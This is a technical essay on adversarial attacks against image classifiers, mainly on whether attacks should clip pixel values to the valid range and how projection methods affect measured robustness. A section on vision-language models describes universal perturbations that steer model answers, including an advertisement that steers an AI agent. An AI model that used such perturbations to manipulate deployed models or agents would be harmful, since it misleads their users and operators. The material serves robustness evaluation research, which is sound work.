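If a model's weights are published, the developer can build the clamp into the released model, but anyone who downloads the model can remove the clamp. Removing it matters only if that person then runs the model for others.

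Floating-point arrays can also contain the special value "not a number", which the standard clipping functions in PyTorch and NumPy don't remove. A program that accepts arrays from strangers should reject such inputs. It could also reject out-of-range values, which would reveal attempts to submit them, but a strict check may refuse harmless images that resizing has pushed slightly out of range.

Evaluators should not count the clamp as extra robustness. The clamp is flat outside the pixel range, so the gradient for an out-of-range pixel is zero. An attack that moves pixels out of range may get stuck and make the model look more robust than it is.

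### Attacks on vision-language models

Recent work on attacks against vision-language models doesn't include an example of out-of-range inputs fooling a real product. These attacks are a natural place to look for one because they often work close to the normalised tensor.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Semantic Router*. They train a single perturbation, either a 6-pixel frame or four small corner patches, that makes a model give different chosen answers to different kinds of scene. They search for it in normalised space instead of pixel space. Across their tests, searching in pixel space cut the success rate by an average of 49.5 percentage points. On Qwen2.5-VL, with the frame and five chosen answers, success fell from 66% to zero.

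Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more stable search. It did not come from exceeding the pixel range, because they clip the perturbation after every step to the normalised equivalents of 0 and 1. Without this clipping, the conversion back to pixels would distort the perturbation.

Their printed algorithm limits the perturbation but not the sum of the image and the perturbation, which is what the model receives. With the ResNet-50 constants, for example, the red value of a white pixel could rise to 1.515, or 386 on the 8-bit scale. Unless their code clips the sum somewhere else, we cannot tell from the reported success rates how much of the attack would survive in a saved image.

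Li and colleagues state that they tested a digital, white-box setting, and that lighting and motion blur need further study. They consider a web advertisement that steers an AI agent to be a realistic scenario. An agent would normally receive the advertisement as an image file or a screenshot, so values above white would be lost before the image reached the model.

Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) found in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* that saving an attacked image with 8-bit values and reloading it could break the attack. They responded by clipping during the search and making the image less sensitive to rounding. Before those changes, their attack worked on a floating-point tensor but might not have worked on an uploaded file.

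Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, attack CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. They use a softer limit, a penalty that grows as pixel values move outside chosen bounds. Bounds of 0 and 1 gave an average score of almost 0.66, compared with about 0.64 for −0.17 and 0.90 and about 0.65 for −0.80 and 0.50, so allowing negative values brought no visible gain. *FoCLIP* does not test upper bounds above 1. Because a penalty only discourages out-of-range values, an image made this way must still be clipped before it can count as evidence about a file.

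These results show that models are vulnerable to attackers who know the weights, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues found this vulnerability using valid 8-bit images. None of the results shows a deployed system accepting an out-of-range value.

### Is the pixel range a fair limit on the attacker?

One argument for removing the clip is that attackers never agreed to the evaluator's rules. Gilmer and colleagues make the best-known version of this complaint. They reviewed papers on defences and found that nearly all assume what they call the "standard rules", under which the attacker receives a random image and may add a perturbation of size up to ε. They could not find a real system where an attacker has to work this way. Their own list of action spaces runs from tight to loose:

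- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** nobody may be able to tell the image from the original. They found no compelling real example.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker may change anything as long as the content remains, like someone who illegally streams a boxing match and crops the picture to escape detection.
- **Non-suspicious input:** any input will do if it looks normal to a person.
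- **Content-constrained input:** the input has to carry something, such as the advertisement in a spam email.
- **Unconstrained input:** anything goes, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

The pixel range is not in this list or in their formula for the standard rules, but it still applies. They treat limits that come from the attacker's tools, or from the need to act in the physical world, as separate constraints on top of any action space. The pixel range is a limit of this kind, as is the stolen phone's hardware, since the thief may present anything at all but has to present it to the phone's sensors.

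*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) provides a direct test. Mądry and colleagues had invited others to attack their defended MNIST model, with the change to each pixel limited to ε = 0.3. Sharma and Chen objected that this limit "imposes an unrealistic constraint on the attacker" and dropped it. They used three undefended networks to create adversarial images from 1,000 test digits, then tried those images on the defended model. Their preferred attack, EAD, keeps the sum of the changes small but lets individual pixels change a lot.

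When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, EAD succeeded on 98.5% of the images at its best setting. PGD succeeded on 68.5% at a budget of 0.6, and its successful images had about twice as much total change as EAD's. When any wrong label counted as success, both attacks came close to 100%, but PGD's total change was almost five times EAD's.

Yet the problem that EAD solves requires every pixel to stay between 0 and 1. In EAD's 98.5% result, the largest change per image averaged 1.0 to the precision reported, so in practically every successful image some pixel went from black to white or from white to black, the most the pixel range allows. Sharma and Chen had reached this limit and did not object to it.

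It was right to treat ε, the limit on perturbation size, differently from the limit on pixel values. The evaluator chooses ε, usually as a rough stand-in for what people notice. An attacker can change a pixel by 0.4 instead of 0.3, and the file, the camera and the model will all accept the result. But an 8-bit file cannot store a pixel value of 1.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. The complaint about ε therefore applies to the pixel range only where that range is also a convention, for instance when a program takes floating-point arrays and the evaluator assumed 0 to 1 out of habit.

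The other argument for removing the clip is that an evaluator may want to know how sensitive the network is as a function, regardless of whether its inputs are images or what an attacker could do. Some mathematical guarantees of robustness also cover out-of-range inputs. Gilmer and colleagues accept this kind of motive, suggesting that much of the work on small perturbations would be better presented as a contribution to machine learning than to security. They also report that Goodfellow and colleagues intended the norm-limited version as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. Measuring sensitivity is a good reason to run an unclipped attack, provided nobody reads the result as a security finding.

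The argument for keeping the clip is that impossible inputs pose no threat, and defending against them can reduce accuracy. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of what attackers are assumed to know, describes how practical restrictions on an attacker become mathematical constraints on the attacked image. It adds that poorly defined attacker capabilities put an extra burden on the defender. A team that trains its model to resist values of 1.05 may lose accuracy on ordinary images, when a clamp would have given the same protection without that loss.

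Comparisons between attacks are also unreliable when some are clipped and others aren't. Suya and colleagues found that claims to have beaten earlier attacks often fail once the older attack gets the same access as the new one. An unclipped attack has a similar advantage over a clipped baseline. If it does worse on the same model and budget, the evaluator should suspect that its search is inadequate. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion". A strictly more powerful attacker can always copy a weaker one, so a lower success rate means that the evaluation is incomplete.

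On balance, the pixel range belongs in the threat model whenever the route to the model enforces it, which covers most deployed image classifiers. An evaluator who leaves it out of a security claim should be able to name the program that accepts out-of-range values and say who can call it. Gilmer and colleagues similarly say that any set of rules studied for security needs at least one motivating example. Developers who release a model's weights can't know which route later users will choose, but they can build a clamp into the model and report the clipped result, which also holds for array inputs as long as the clamp stays in place.

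## Estimating how much clipping changes attack success

Every perturbation that stays within the budget and keeps the image valid is also allowed without clipping, so the true success rate is at least as high without clipping as with it.

The measured success rate can be lower without clipping than with it because an attack tries only a tiny part of the allowed set. Without the range limit, the search follows different gradients to different images, and after the same number of steps it may have found a less effective one. The evaluator can correct for this by counting the unclipped attack on an image as successful if either the clipped or the unclipped run succeeded.

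Comparing a clipped attack from one library with an unclipped attack from another reveals very little about clipping, because the quality of the search can easily matter more than the clip. Cinà and colleagues give each attack implementation an "optimality" score, which reaches 100% if the attack matches, on every image, the smallest successful perturbation that any tested attack found. They tested several versions of APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, the original code scored 90.9% and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version scored about 26%. They attribute the gap to the toolbox's use of five random starts instead of one, which used up the limit of 2,000 passes through the model. On ImageNet under ℓ2, two versions with different default loss functions scored 95.9% and 36.2%.

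### The effect on a linear score

A linear model shows how much clipping can weaken an attack. Suppose a higher score Σ w_i x_i brings the model closer to predicting a wrong label, where w_i is the weight of pixel value x_i. An ℓ∞ attack raises values with positive weights and lowers values with negative ones. Each value moves by the full budget ε without clipping, but with clipping it moves by the smaller of ε and r_i, the distance to the end of the pixel range in the attack's direction. This distance is 1 − x_i for a value the attack raises and x_i for one it lowers.

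gain without clipping = ε · Σ |w_i|

gain with clipping = Σ |w_i| · min(ε, r_i)

In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) increase the budget until the second sum is large enough to change the label. This gives the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that fools a linear classifier with a valid image.

The three-pixel image (0.20, 0.50, 0.98) from earlier can serve as an example, with weights 2, −1 and 3 and a budget of 8/255. Clipping affects only the third pixel, which can rise by 0.02 instead of the full 0.031. The gain is 0.154 with clipping, which is 82% of the 0.188 gained without it.

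The estimate for a whole image assumes that all weights have the same size and random signs, and that every value other than 0 or 1 is at least ε from both limits. Clipping then has an even chance of blocking the change to each value at 0 or 1.

- **80% of values at 0.** The attack wants to lower half of these and cannot. It loses 40% of the gain and keeps 60%.
- **5% of values at a limit.** Half of these are blocked, so the attack loses 2.5% and keeps 97.5%.

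Random signs fall between two extremes. On a white page, clipping would remove all of the gain from a perturbation that brightens every pixel and none of the gain from one that darkens every pixel.

Under ℓ∞, clipping afterwards reduces a linear attack's gain no more than enforcing the pixel range during the search does, because the best change to one pixel does not depend on the others. Under ℓ2, the pixels share a budget, so a range-aware attack can reallocate the blocked pixels' part to other pixels. Under the same assumptions, if a fraction p of the values is blocked, clipping afterwards keeps 1 − p of the gain, while a range-aware attack keeps √(1 − p). In the first case above, these are 60% and 77%.

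Random noise has the same problem. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) points out that a noise attack does not use its whole budget if it scales its perturbation to the budget and then clips the image. An evaluator who compares clipped noise with an unclipped attack at the same nominal ε gives the noise a smaller perturbation.

### From gain to success rate

An attack succeeds on an image if the gain exceeds the image's margin, which is the amount the score must rise before the label changes. Clipping therefore turns a success into a failure only when the margin lies between the clipped and unclipped gains. As a result, the share of successes that remains after clipping can differ from the share of the gain that remains.

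Suppose the unclipped gain is 10 for every image and the margins are spread evenly from 0 to 20. The unclipped attack fools 50% of the images. If clipping leaves 97.5% of the gain, the rate falls to 48.75%, and if it leaves 60%, the rate falls to 30%. Now suppose the margins run only from 0 to 5, as they might for an undefended model under a generous budget. The attack then fools every image in all three cases, so clipping would appear to have no effect in a comparison at that budget.

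Minimum-norm attacks are at the other extreme, since they stop as soon as the label changes. DeepFool goes only 2% past the boundary, so on a linear model, the attack fails if clipping the finished image removes more than about 2% of the gain. Clipping would remove more than that even in the case with 5% of values at a limit.

### Pixel statistics of MNIST and CIFAR-10

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) measured how much room real images leave for an attack. For each pixel value, they took the width of the interval allowed by both the attack budget and the pixel range. They multiplied these widths across the image and reported the average logarithm of the product in bits.

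We can use these figures to estimate how much of the attack's gain remains after clipping. The interval for a pixel value is 2ε wide if the value has enough room on both sides, and ε wide if the value is 0 or 1. Halving the width loses one bit. If the perturbation's signs are random, the width divided by 2ε is also the average share of that value's gain that remains after clipping.

For MNIST at ε = 0.3, the average image loses 720 bits over 784 values, or 0.92 bits per value. With equal weights, 53% to 54% of the gain survives clipping, depending on how the loss is spread over the pixels. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the average image loses 84 bits over 3,072 values, and 98% to 99% of the gain survives. Clipping therefore hurts the attacker slightly more on real MNIST than in the case with 80% of values at 0, and slightly less on CIFAR-10 than in the case with 5% of values at a limit.

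Nobody seems to have published the same figures for ImageNet. Its photographs probably resemble CIFAR-10 more than MNIST, although those with overexposed skies or products on white backgrounds will lose more of the perturbation to clipping. For any dataset, an evaluator can estimate the share that survives by capping each pixel value's distances to the upper and lower limits at ε, adding them, dividing by 2ε, and averaging over all values. This estimate gives every value equal weight and assumes random signs. A better one takes the weights and signs from the model's gradient at each image, which requires one backward pass per image, but it covers only the first step of an attack.

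### Sparse attacks

The linear estimate predicts a much larger loss from clipping for ℓ1 attacks. An attack that ignores the pixel range raises a linear score most by putting its whole ℓ1 budget on the value with the largest weight. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses an ℓ1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, where the standard budgets are 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. A value can change by at most 1 within the pixel range, so clipping removes at least 11/12 of the gain from a change of 12.

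The ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each by only 0.009. Most pixels in a photograph have that much room.

The loss in attack success under ℓ1 is largely avoidable. Croce and Hein show that when pixel values must stay in range, the best step pushes the value with the largest weight to its limit, then the next largest, until the budget is gone. This step gains less than an unclipped one only to the extent that the later weights are smaller than the first. A budget of 12 has to cover at least 12 values. For an image of uniformly random pixels, they calculate that the expected number is more than twice the budget, so more than 24 values here. This is consistent with a random value having 0.5 of room on average. Their full attack also needs an exact projection.

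*SparseFool* tested ℓ1-DeepFool, which replaces DeepFool's ℓ2 step with an ℓ1 step, on the ImageNet network VGG-16. Without clipping, the attack fooled the network on almost 100% of images while changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 255 reduced the fooling rate to 13%. Clipping inside the attack's loop did not improve the rate.

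A likely reason is that the attack keeps choosing a pixel whose value is already at its limit. *SparseFool* instead proposes changing one value at a time, starting with the one with the largest weight. If that value reaches its limit before the image reaches the estimated boundary, the method stops changing it and moves on to the next.

The fall to 13% shows how much ℓ1-DeepFool relied on impossible pixel values, but it does not show that VGG-16 resists sparse attacks on valid images. ℓ1-DeepFool is also a minimum-norm attack, so it stops just past the decision boundary, and clipping even a small part of the perturbation can undo it. A fixed-budget attack that went well past the boundary might have succeeded more often after clipping.

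### Does clipping matter for ℓ2 and ℓ∞?

*SparseFool* argues that clipping should have little effect on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks because they change almost every pixel by a small amount, which should push few values out of range. It gives no measurements to support this, but the CIFAR-10 figures suggest that the argument is reasonable for photographs under the usual fixed budgets.

The argument does not hold for MNIST, where most pixels are black and a common budget is 0.3. Scanned text and X-ray images with black borders probably have the same problem, although their budgets are usually smaller.

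The effect of clipping depends on the type of perturbation as well as the dataset. In *SmoothFool*, Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019) searched for smooth ℓ2 perturbations, which vary slowly across the image and can look like a shadow. Smooth perturbations have to be larger because smoothing turns them away from the most efficient direction. On VGG-16 with ImageNet images, their average ℓ2 size was 0.58, compared with 0.25 for DeepFool.

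Dabouei and colleagues found that the larger steps often took images outside the pixel range. Ordinary clipping then made the perturbations less smooth, because it cuts off each pixel separately and leaves sharp edges. They replaced it with a procedure that spreads each correction over the neighbouring pixels and repeats until the whole image is valid. Their results show that ℓ2 perturbations can often leave the range, but they do not report success rates with and without the range limit, so we cannot tell how many successes depend on leaving the range.

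### A direct comparison at equal budget

Ding and colleagues ran the most useful test, comparing PGD with and without clipping to the valid pixel range at the same ε. They had noticed that networks became more robust when trained and tested on images with more extreme pixel values. Pushing every CIFAR-10 value to 0 or 1 raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 79.7%. They ran the test to check one possible explanation, that such images leave an attack less room within the pixel range.

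They made several versions of each dataset. Smoothing softened the edges of the MNIST digits, and saturation pushed CIFAR-10 values toward 0 and 1. They trained a separate network against PGD on each version. The attack took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, with ε = 0.3, and 10 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. The table compares some of their results with the linear estimate, calculated from their bit counts as above.

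| Images | Linear gain that survives clipping | Robust accuracy with the range | Robust accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, every value 0 or 1 | 50% | 98.1% | 96.1% |
| MNIST, original | 53–54% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 3 pixels | 54–56% | 91.3% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 pixels | 56–58% | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 98–99% | 43.2% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92–94% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
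| CIFAR-10, every value 0 or 1 | 50% | 79.7% | 79.4% |

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, removing clipping raised the attack success rate from 49.4% to 49.6% of correctly classified images. This agrees with the linear estimate, which predicts little gain. On ordinary MNIST images, the estimate predicts almost twice as much gain for the unclipped attack as for the clipped one, but removing clipping did not change robust accuracy.

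The linear estimate fails on MNIST because it describes a single linear score, and these networks had trained against perturbations of exactly this size. Ding and colleagues refer to earlier findings that adversarial examples lie along particular directions rather than in small pockets scattered through the space. If so, the extra perturbations allowed without clipping help an attack only if they lie in one of those directions. Their number is therefore a poor guide to how much attack success changes, even though the unclipped set is about 2^720 times as large as the clipped set for the average MNIST image.

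The largest difference was on MNIST images with every value at 0 or 1. Without clipping, robust accuracy fell by two percentage points and the attack success rate more than tripled, from 0.8% to 2.8%. A paper that reported only the unclipped success rate for this network would seriously overstate how often an attacker could succeed with valid images.

On the smoothed digits, measured robust accuracy was slightly higher without the range. The containment argument rules this out for true robust accuracy, so the unclipped search must have missed some perturbations that the clipped search found. On the digits smoothed over 5 pixels, measured accuracy was 89.9% without clipping and 89.6% with it, so the true unclipped accuracy is at most 89.6%. Ding and colleagues suggest that the range may have kept the search in an easier region. The difference is about 30 of 10,000 test images, and different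 random starting points might account for part of it.

These results support *SparseFool*'s view that the valid pixel range matters little under ℓ∞, even on a dataset where many values fall outside it. But they cover only networks trained to resist the attack, one budget per dataset and fairly short searches. They also compare two separate searches, one with clipping and one without, whereas *SparseFool*'s claim is about clipping a finished image. An image found without clipping may depend on impossible pixel values, and so fail once clipped, even if a search restricted to valid values could have succeeded.

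Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018), in *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks*, report the effect of budget clipping, rather than pixel clipping, on a single image. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack to change a picture of a guitar so that a classifier would call it a potpie, then clipped the result to within 4 steps out of 255 of the original. The classifier's confidence in "potpie" was 95% before clipping and 88% after. The alternative attack they propose stays within both the budget and the pixel range throughout.

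### An experiment to fill the gap

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare attack success with and without clipping at the same perturbation budget, and apparently no study from any year does so for ImageNet or for undefended networks. The benchmark by Cinà and colleagues doesn't include this comparison because it defines every attack as keeping pixels within the valid range.

The missing experiment is cheap. It needs one implementation of an attack in which a single setting turns the range limit on or off, with the same images, random seeds and number of steps throughout. For each image, the evaluator would record four results:

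1. The attack searches without the range, and the model receives the unclipped image.
2. The evaluator clips the image from the first run and tests it again.
3. The attack searches with the range in force at every step.
4. The attack starts from the image that the third run produced and continues without the range, keeping the best image it finds.

The drop in attack success from the first result to the second measures how much the unclipped attack relied on impossible pixel values. The difference between the third and fourth results estimates how much the valid pixel range limits an attacker. The fourth run can never do worse than the third, which is consistent with the containment argument. If the first run succeeds on an image where the fourth fails, the evaluator should count that image as a success for the fourth run.

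The models should include an undefended and an adversarially trained network on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The evaluator should attack each network at several budgets, with separate runs for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. A single budget could hide the effect of clipping, because an undefended network may fail on every image at 8/255 with or without it. For each image, the evaluator should also save the share of values outside the valid range and the gain that survives clipping, as calculated from the gradient. These records would show whether the linear estimate is useful on real networks.

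Both rules apply to the same images, so the evaluator should count the images on which the outcomes differ. Suppose that, of 10,000 images, the attack succeeds on 50 only in the first run and on 30 only in the third. The success rates then differ by 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.09 points. This suggests a real difference between the two searches, but repeating both with several random seeds would show whether it persists.

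## Keeping the attack inside the pixel range while it searches

An attack that must produce a valid image can enforce the pixel range in several ways. It can clip the image after each step, include the clip in the loss function, express each pixel through a formula that only gives valid values, or project onto the range and the perturbation budget together. The evaluator can also let the attack ignore the range while it searches and clip the image afterwards. A poor choice weakens the attack, which makes the model look more robust than it is. With some budgets, whether the final image stays within the budget also depends on the method.

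### Three methods for the pixel range alone

Carlini and Wagner tried three of these methods in their minimum-norm attack.

The simplest method takes a gradient step and then clips every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner warn that this can work poorly if the optimiser uses momentum, which adds part of its earlier steps to each new one. If the optimiser pushes a pixel past white, clipping resets the pixel to 1 but leaves the momentum in place. If the gradient later points towards a darker value, the pixel stays white until the momentum has faded. Basic PGD has no momentum, so it avoids this problem.

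Their second method puts the clip inside the loss. The attack stores an image that may leave the range, but computes the loss on a clipped copy:

f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1))

If a stored pixel value is 1.05, raising it to 1.06 or lowering it to 1.04 does not change the loss, because after clipping the model receives 1 in every case. The gradient for that pixel is therefore zero. A value of 0.9 might suit the attack better, but a zero gradient does not move the pixel toward it, so the pixel can get stuck in what Carlini and Wagner call a flat spot.

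The third method changes the variable. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the attack can write each pixel value as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and search over w, which needs no limits. A w of 0 gives mid-grey, 2 gives 0.982 and −2 gives 0.018. No value of w gives an invalid pixel, so the attack can use any optimiser.

This replaces the flat spot with a small slope. For a pixel value p, a small change in w moves the pixel by 2p(1 − p) times as much, which is 0.5 times at mid-grey but only 0.039 times at 0.98. A pixel that starts at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner scale by slightly more than ½. Their optimiser, Adam, adjusts the step for each variable separately, which should partly make up for the small slopes near black and white.

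They compared the methods on 1,000 MNIST attacks, each aimed at a chosen wrong label. With the loss that they went on to use, every attack succeeded, and the average ℓ2 sizes were:

| Method | Easiest wrong label | Random wrong label | Hardest wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip after each step | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clip inside the loss | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Change of variable (tanh) | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

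Clipping inside the loss needed perturbations 12% to 24% larger than tanh did. Tanh and clipping after each step were within about 2% of each other, and clipping after each step needed slightly smaller perturbations for random and hard labels, despite the concern about momentum. Carlini and Wagner still chose tanh for their ℓ2 attack.

The methods differed more when the loss function was weak. With one weak loss function, attacks targeting random labels succeeded 44% of the time with tanh, 63% with the clip inside the loss function and 74% with a clip after each step. An evaluator whose tanh attack often fails should therefore try another loss function before concluding that the model is robust.

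### Enforcing the budget at the same time

A fixed-budget attack must stay within both the budget and the pixel range. This is straightforward under ℓ∞, because the two limits give each pixel value its own interval, from max(0, x − ε) to min(1, x + ε).

Liu and Lyu (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, stretch the tanh formula over this interval:

δ = a + (b − a) · ½(tanh(w) + 1), where a = −min(x, ε) and b = min(1 − x, ε)

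At their budget of 0.07, a pixel at 0.98 can change by anything from −0.07 to 0.02. As a side effect, a w of 0 now gives the middle of the interval instead of no change. The middle is −0.025 for this pixel and −0.035 for a white one. The attack draws its starting values of w from around 0, so it tends to begin by making white areas slightly grey and black areas slightly lighter.

Liu and Lyu wanted adversarial images that also fool networks other than the one they attacked. Images made by attacking a ResNet-50 fooled a DenseNet-121 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the best earlier attack they tested. But their attack also mixes regions of transformed images and adapts its step size, so this comparison doesn't show how much tanh contributed. The formula works only for ℓ∞, because under ℓ1 or ℓ2 the room left for one pixel depends on how much the attack has changed the others.

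A penalty is another way to avoid flat spots. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) lets the image exceed both the pixel range and the perturbation budget during the search, and adds the square of each overrun to the loss. For a pixel at 0.98 with a budget of 8/255, the upper limit is 1. If the pixel reaches 1.05, the overrun is 0.05 and the slope of the penalty is 0.10, so the gradient pulls the pixel back. The attack gives the penalty more weight as the search goes on.

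A penalty doesn't guarantee a valid image, so at every step Lin and colleagues round a copy of the image to 8-bit values, clip it to both limits and test it on the model. If the copy succeeds, the attack stops. Otherwise, it continues from the unrounded image. They introduced this check after noticing that rounding could undo some successful attacks.

Their method found 0.3% to 1.3% more adversarial examples on average than a strong version of PGD with the same loss, in 11% to 19% less time. Their attack also uses the size of the gradient, while PGD uses only its sign, and part of the gain may come from this difference. The method needs tuning, which is inconvenient for an evaluator who wants a standard test with fixed settings. The best starting tolerance for overruns was 1.5 times the budget for most models, but 5 and 8 times for two others.

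### Storing an unclipped perturbation

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, keep a perturbation that can grow without limit, but show the model only a clipped version of it. They call the method raw gradient descent. It differs by one term from a PGD attack that uses the gradient itself instead of its sign:

- PGD with the raw gradient: δ ← clip(δ) + α · ∇L(x + clip(δ))
- Raw gradient descent: δ ← δ + α · ∇L(x + clip(δ))

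PGD and raw gradient descent both compute the gradient at the clipped image. PGD then continues from the clipped perturbation, whereas raw gradient descent continues from the unclipped one, which keeps a record of how far each value has gone past the limit. Suppose the budget is 8/255 and raw gradient descent's stored change to one pixel has reached 20/255. If the gradient reverses, the stored change has to fall by 12/255 before the clipped pixel starts to change, so only a lasting reversal moves it.

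Raw gradient descent also avoids the zero gradient that a pixel beyond its limit gets when the clip is inside the loss. It takes the gradient from the clipped image and applies it directly to the stored value, so the pixel can still return to the allowed range.

These formulas clip the perturbation to the budget, from −ε to ε, but not to the pixel range. An evaluator could instead clip to the joint interval for each pixel, but Yang and colleagues do not report how that would perform on images with many black or white pixels. Their phrase "non-clipped perturbation" refers only to the stored variable, which they clip to the budget before scoring the attack.

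Raw gradient descent improves only modestly on ordinary PGD. In seven-step attacks on 19 combinations of model and budget, it lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 1.15 percentage points more than ordinary PGD did. The largest difference was on an ImageNet ResNet-50, where accuracy fell from 29.0% to 27.85%. Compared with PGD that uses the raw gradient, the drop was as large as 5.7 points, so keeping the overshoot clearly helps an attack of that type. The advantage over ordinary PGD shrank as the number of steps grew. When Yang and colleagues used raw gradient descent for the first two of 100 steps in AutoAttack's version of PGD, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.33 points.

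Attacks that transfer to other networks benefited more. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, images made on a ResNet-50 fooled a DenseNet-121 79.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% for PGD. The method may be worth trying for transfer attacks or very short searches, but it would rarely change the conclusion of a long white-box evaluation.

### Projecting onto both limits

For an ℓ∞ budget, clipping after each step gives exactly the nearest image that satisfies both the budget and the pixel range. Each pixel value has its own allowed interval, and clipping to the budget and then to the pixel range moves any value outside that interval to its nearest end. The order of the two clips makes no difference.

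Under ℓ2, attack code usually scales the whole change down to size ε and then clips the image. If clipping alters any pixels, the change ends up smaller than ε, which wastes part of the budget that the other pixels could have used. An exact projection also scales and clips, but with the scaling factor chosen so that the change has size ε after clipping. If clipping alone brings the change within the budget, no scaling is needed.

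The waste can be much larger under ℓ1. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein argue that an attack should search the intersection of the box of valid images and the ℓ1 ball, which contains every image whose total change from x is at most ε. Two earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD projected onto the ball and then clipped to the box. The result always satisfies both limits, but it is often not the valid point nearest to the one being projected.

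For example, an attack with an ℓ1 budget of 0.4 starts from a two-pixel image, x = (0.9, 0.5). A gradient step takes the image to u = (1.5, 0.7), a total change of 0.8. To project onto the ℓ1 ball, the code subtracts the same amount from every change, stopping at zero, until the total is within the budget. Here it subtracts 0.2 from the changes of 0.6 and 0.2, leaving 0.4 and 0.

| Image | First pixel | Second pixel | Total change |
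|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After the gradient step | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Nearest point in the ball | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The same point, clipped | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Exact projection | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The ball projection gives the whole budget of 0.4 to the first pixel and cancels the change to the second. Clipping then reduces the first pixel's change to 0.1, the most it has room for, so the attack uses only a quarter of its budget.

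The exact projection takes the available room into account from the start. Let r_i be the distance from x_i to the end of the pixel range in the direction of u_i. The projected image z is then

z_i = x_i + sign(u_i − x_i) · max(0, min(|u_i − x_i| − λ, r_i))

Here λ is 0 if the changes fit the budget after each is cut to its available room. Otherwise λ is the value that makes their total equal to ε. In the example, the first pixel has 0.1 of room and a proposed change of 0.6, so it moves by 0.1. The second has 0.5 of room and moves by the full 0.2. The total is 0.3, so λ is 0, and the remaining 0.1 of the budget is available for the next step.

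With a budget of 0.2, these changes would be too large. Setting λ to 0.1 gives (1.0, 0.6), which uses exactly 0.2. The first pixel keeps its whole change because subtracting 0.1 from its unclipped change of 0.6 still leaves more than enough to reach white.

Swapping the two operations, so that the code clips to the range first and then projects onto the ball, helps but does not give the exact projection. It uses as much of the budget as the exact projection does, but with the budget of 0.2 it returns (0.95, 0.65), which is farther from u than (1.0, 0.6) is.

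Croce and Hein prove that the exact projection is never closer to the original image in ℓ1 distance than the ball-then-clip result, and that it is usually farther away when the ball projection leaves the pixel range. They say the older method "hides" part of the allowed set. The attack may start a step near the edge of the set, where the most harmful images tend to be, and the older method then pulls it back towards the original. In their simulations with random images, this effect was strongest for steps that changed fewer than about 50 values. SLIDE, one of the two earlier attacks, changes 31 values per step on CIFAR-10.

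For the exact projection, the code has to sort a list of 2d numbers to find λ, which takes essentially the same time as projecting onto the ball alone.

### Robust accuracy with the exact projection

Croce and Hein ran several attacks with both projections on two CIFAR-10 models. The exact projection gave a higher loss and lower robust accuracy in almost every case. It helped the two older attacks slightly and Croce and Hein's own attack, ℓ1-APGD, considerably more.

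ℓ1-APGD differs from SLIDE in other ways too. It begins by changing 20% of the pixel values at each step and adjusts this share as it goes. It also spends the first 30% of its steps with three times the real budget, the next 30% with twice the budget and only the last 40% with the budget itself. The pixel range stays in force throughout. The attack can therefore explore beyond the budget, but it never computes a gradient at an invalid image.

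The table gives robust accuracy in percent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. SLIDE and ℓ1-APGD ran for 100 steps. ℓ1-AutoAttack combines two other attacks with ten 100-step runs of ℓ1-APGD, five for each of two loss functions.

| Model | Clean accuracy | SLIDE, ε = 12 | ℓ1-APGD, ε = 12 | ℓ1-AutoAttack, ε = 12 | ℓ1-AutoAttack, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ1-APGD | 87.1 | 66.6 | 61.3 | 60.3 | 70.6 |
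| Trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 82.1 | 53.2 | 49.7 | 46.5 | 58.2 |
| Trained against ℓ2 | 89.1 | 32.3 | 27.1 | 24.0 | 42.9 |
| Trained against ℓ∞ | 88.7 | 14.2 | 8.0 | 4.9 | 16.0 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 79.4 | 33.3 | 41.4 | 16.9 | 22.4 |

In the first four rows, ℓ1-APGD finds 3.5 to 6.2 percentage points more failures than SLIDE. These differences reflect all the changes to the attack, so they overstate the effect of the projection alone. The model in the second row had a published robust accuracy of 53.0%, about what SLIDE measures, but ℓ1-AutoAttack lowered it to 46.5%.

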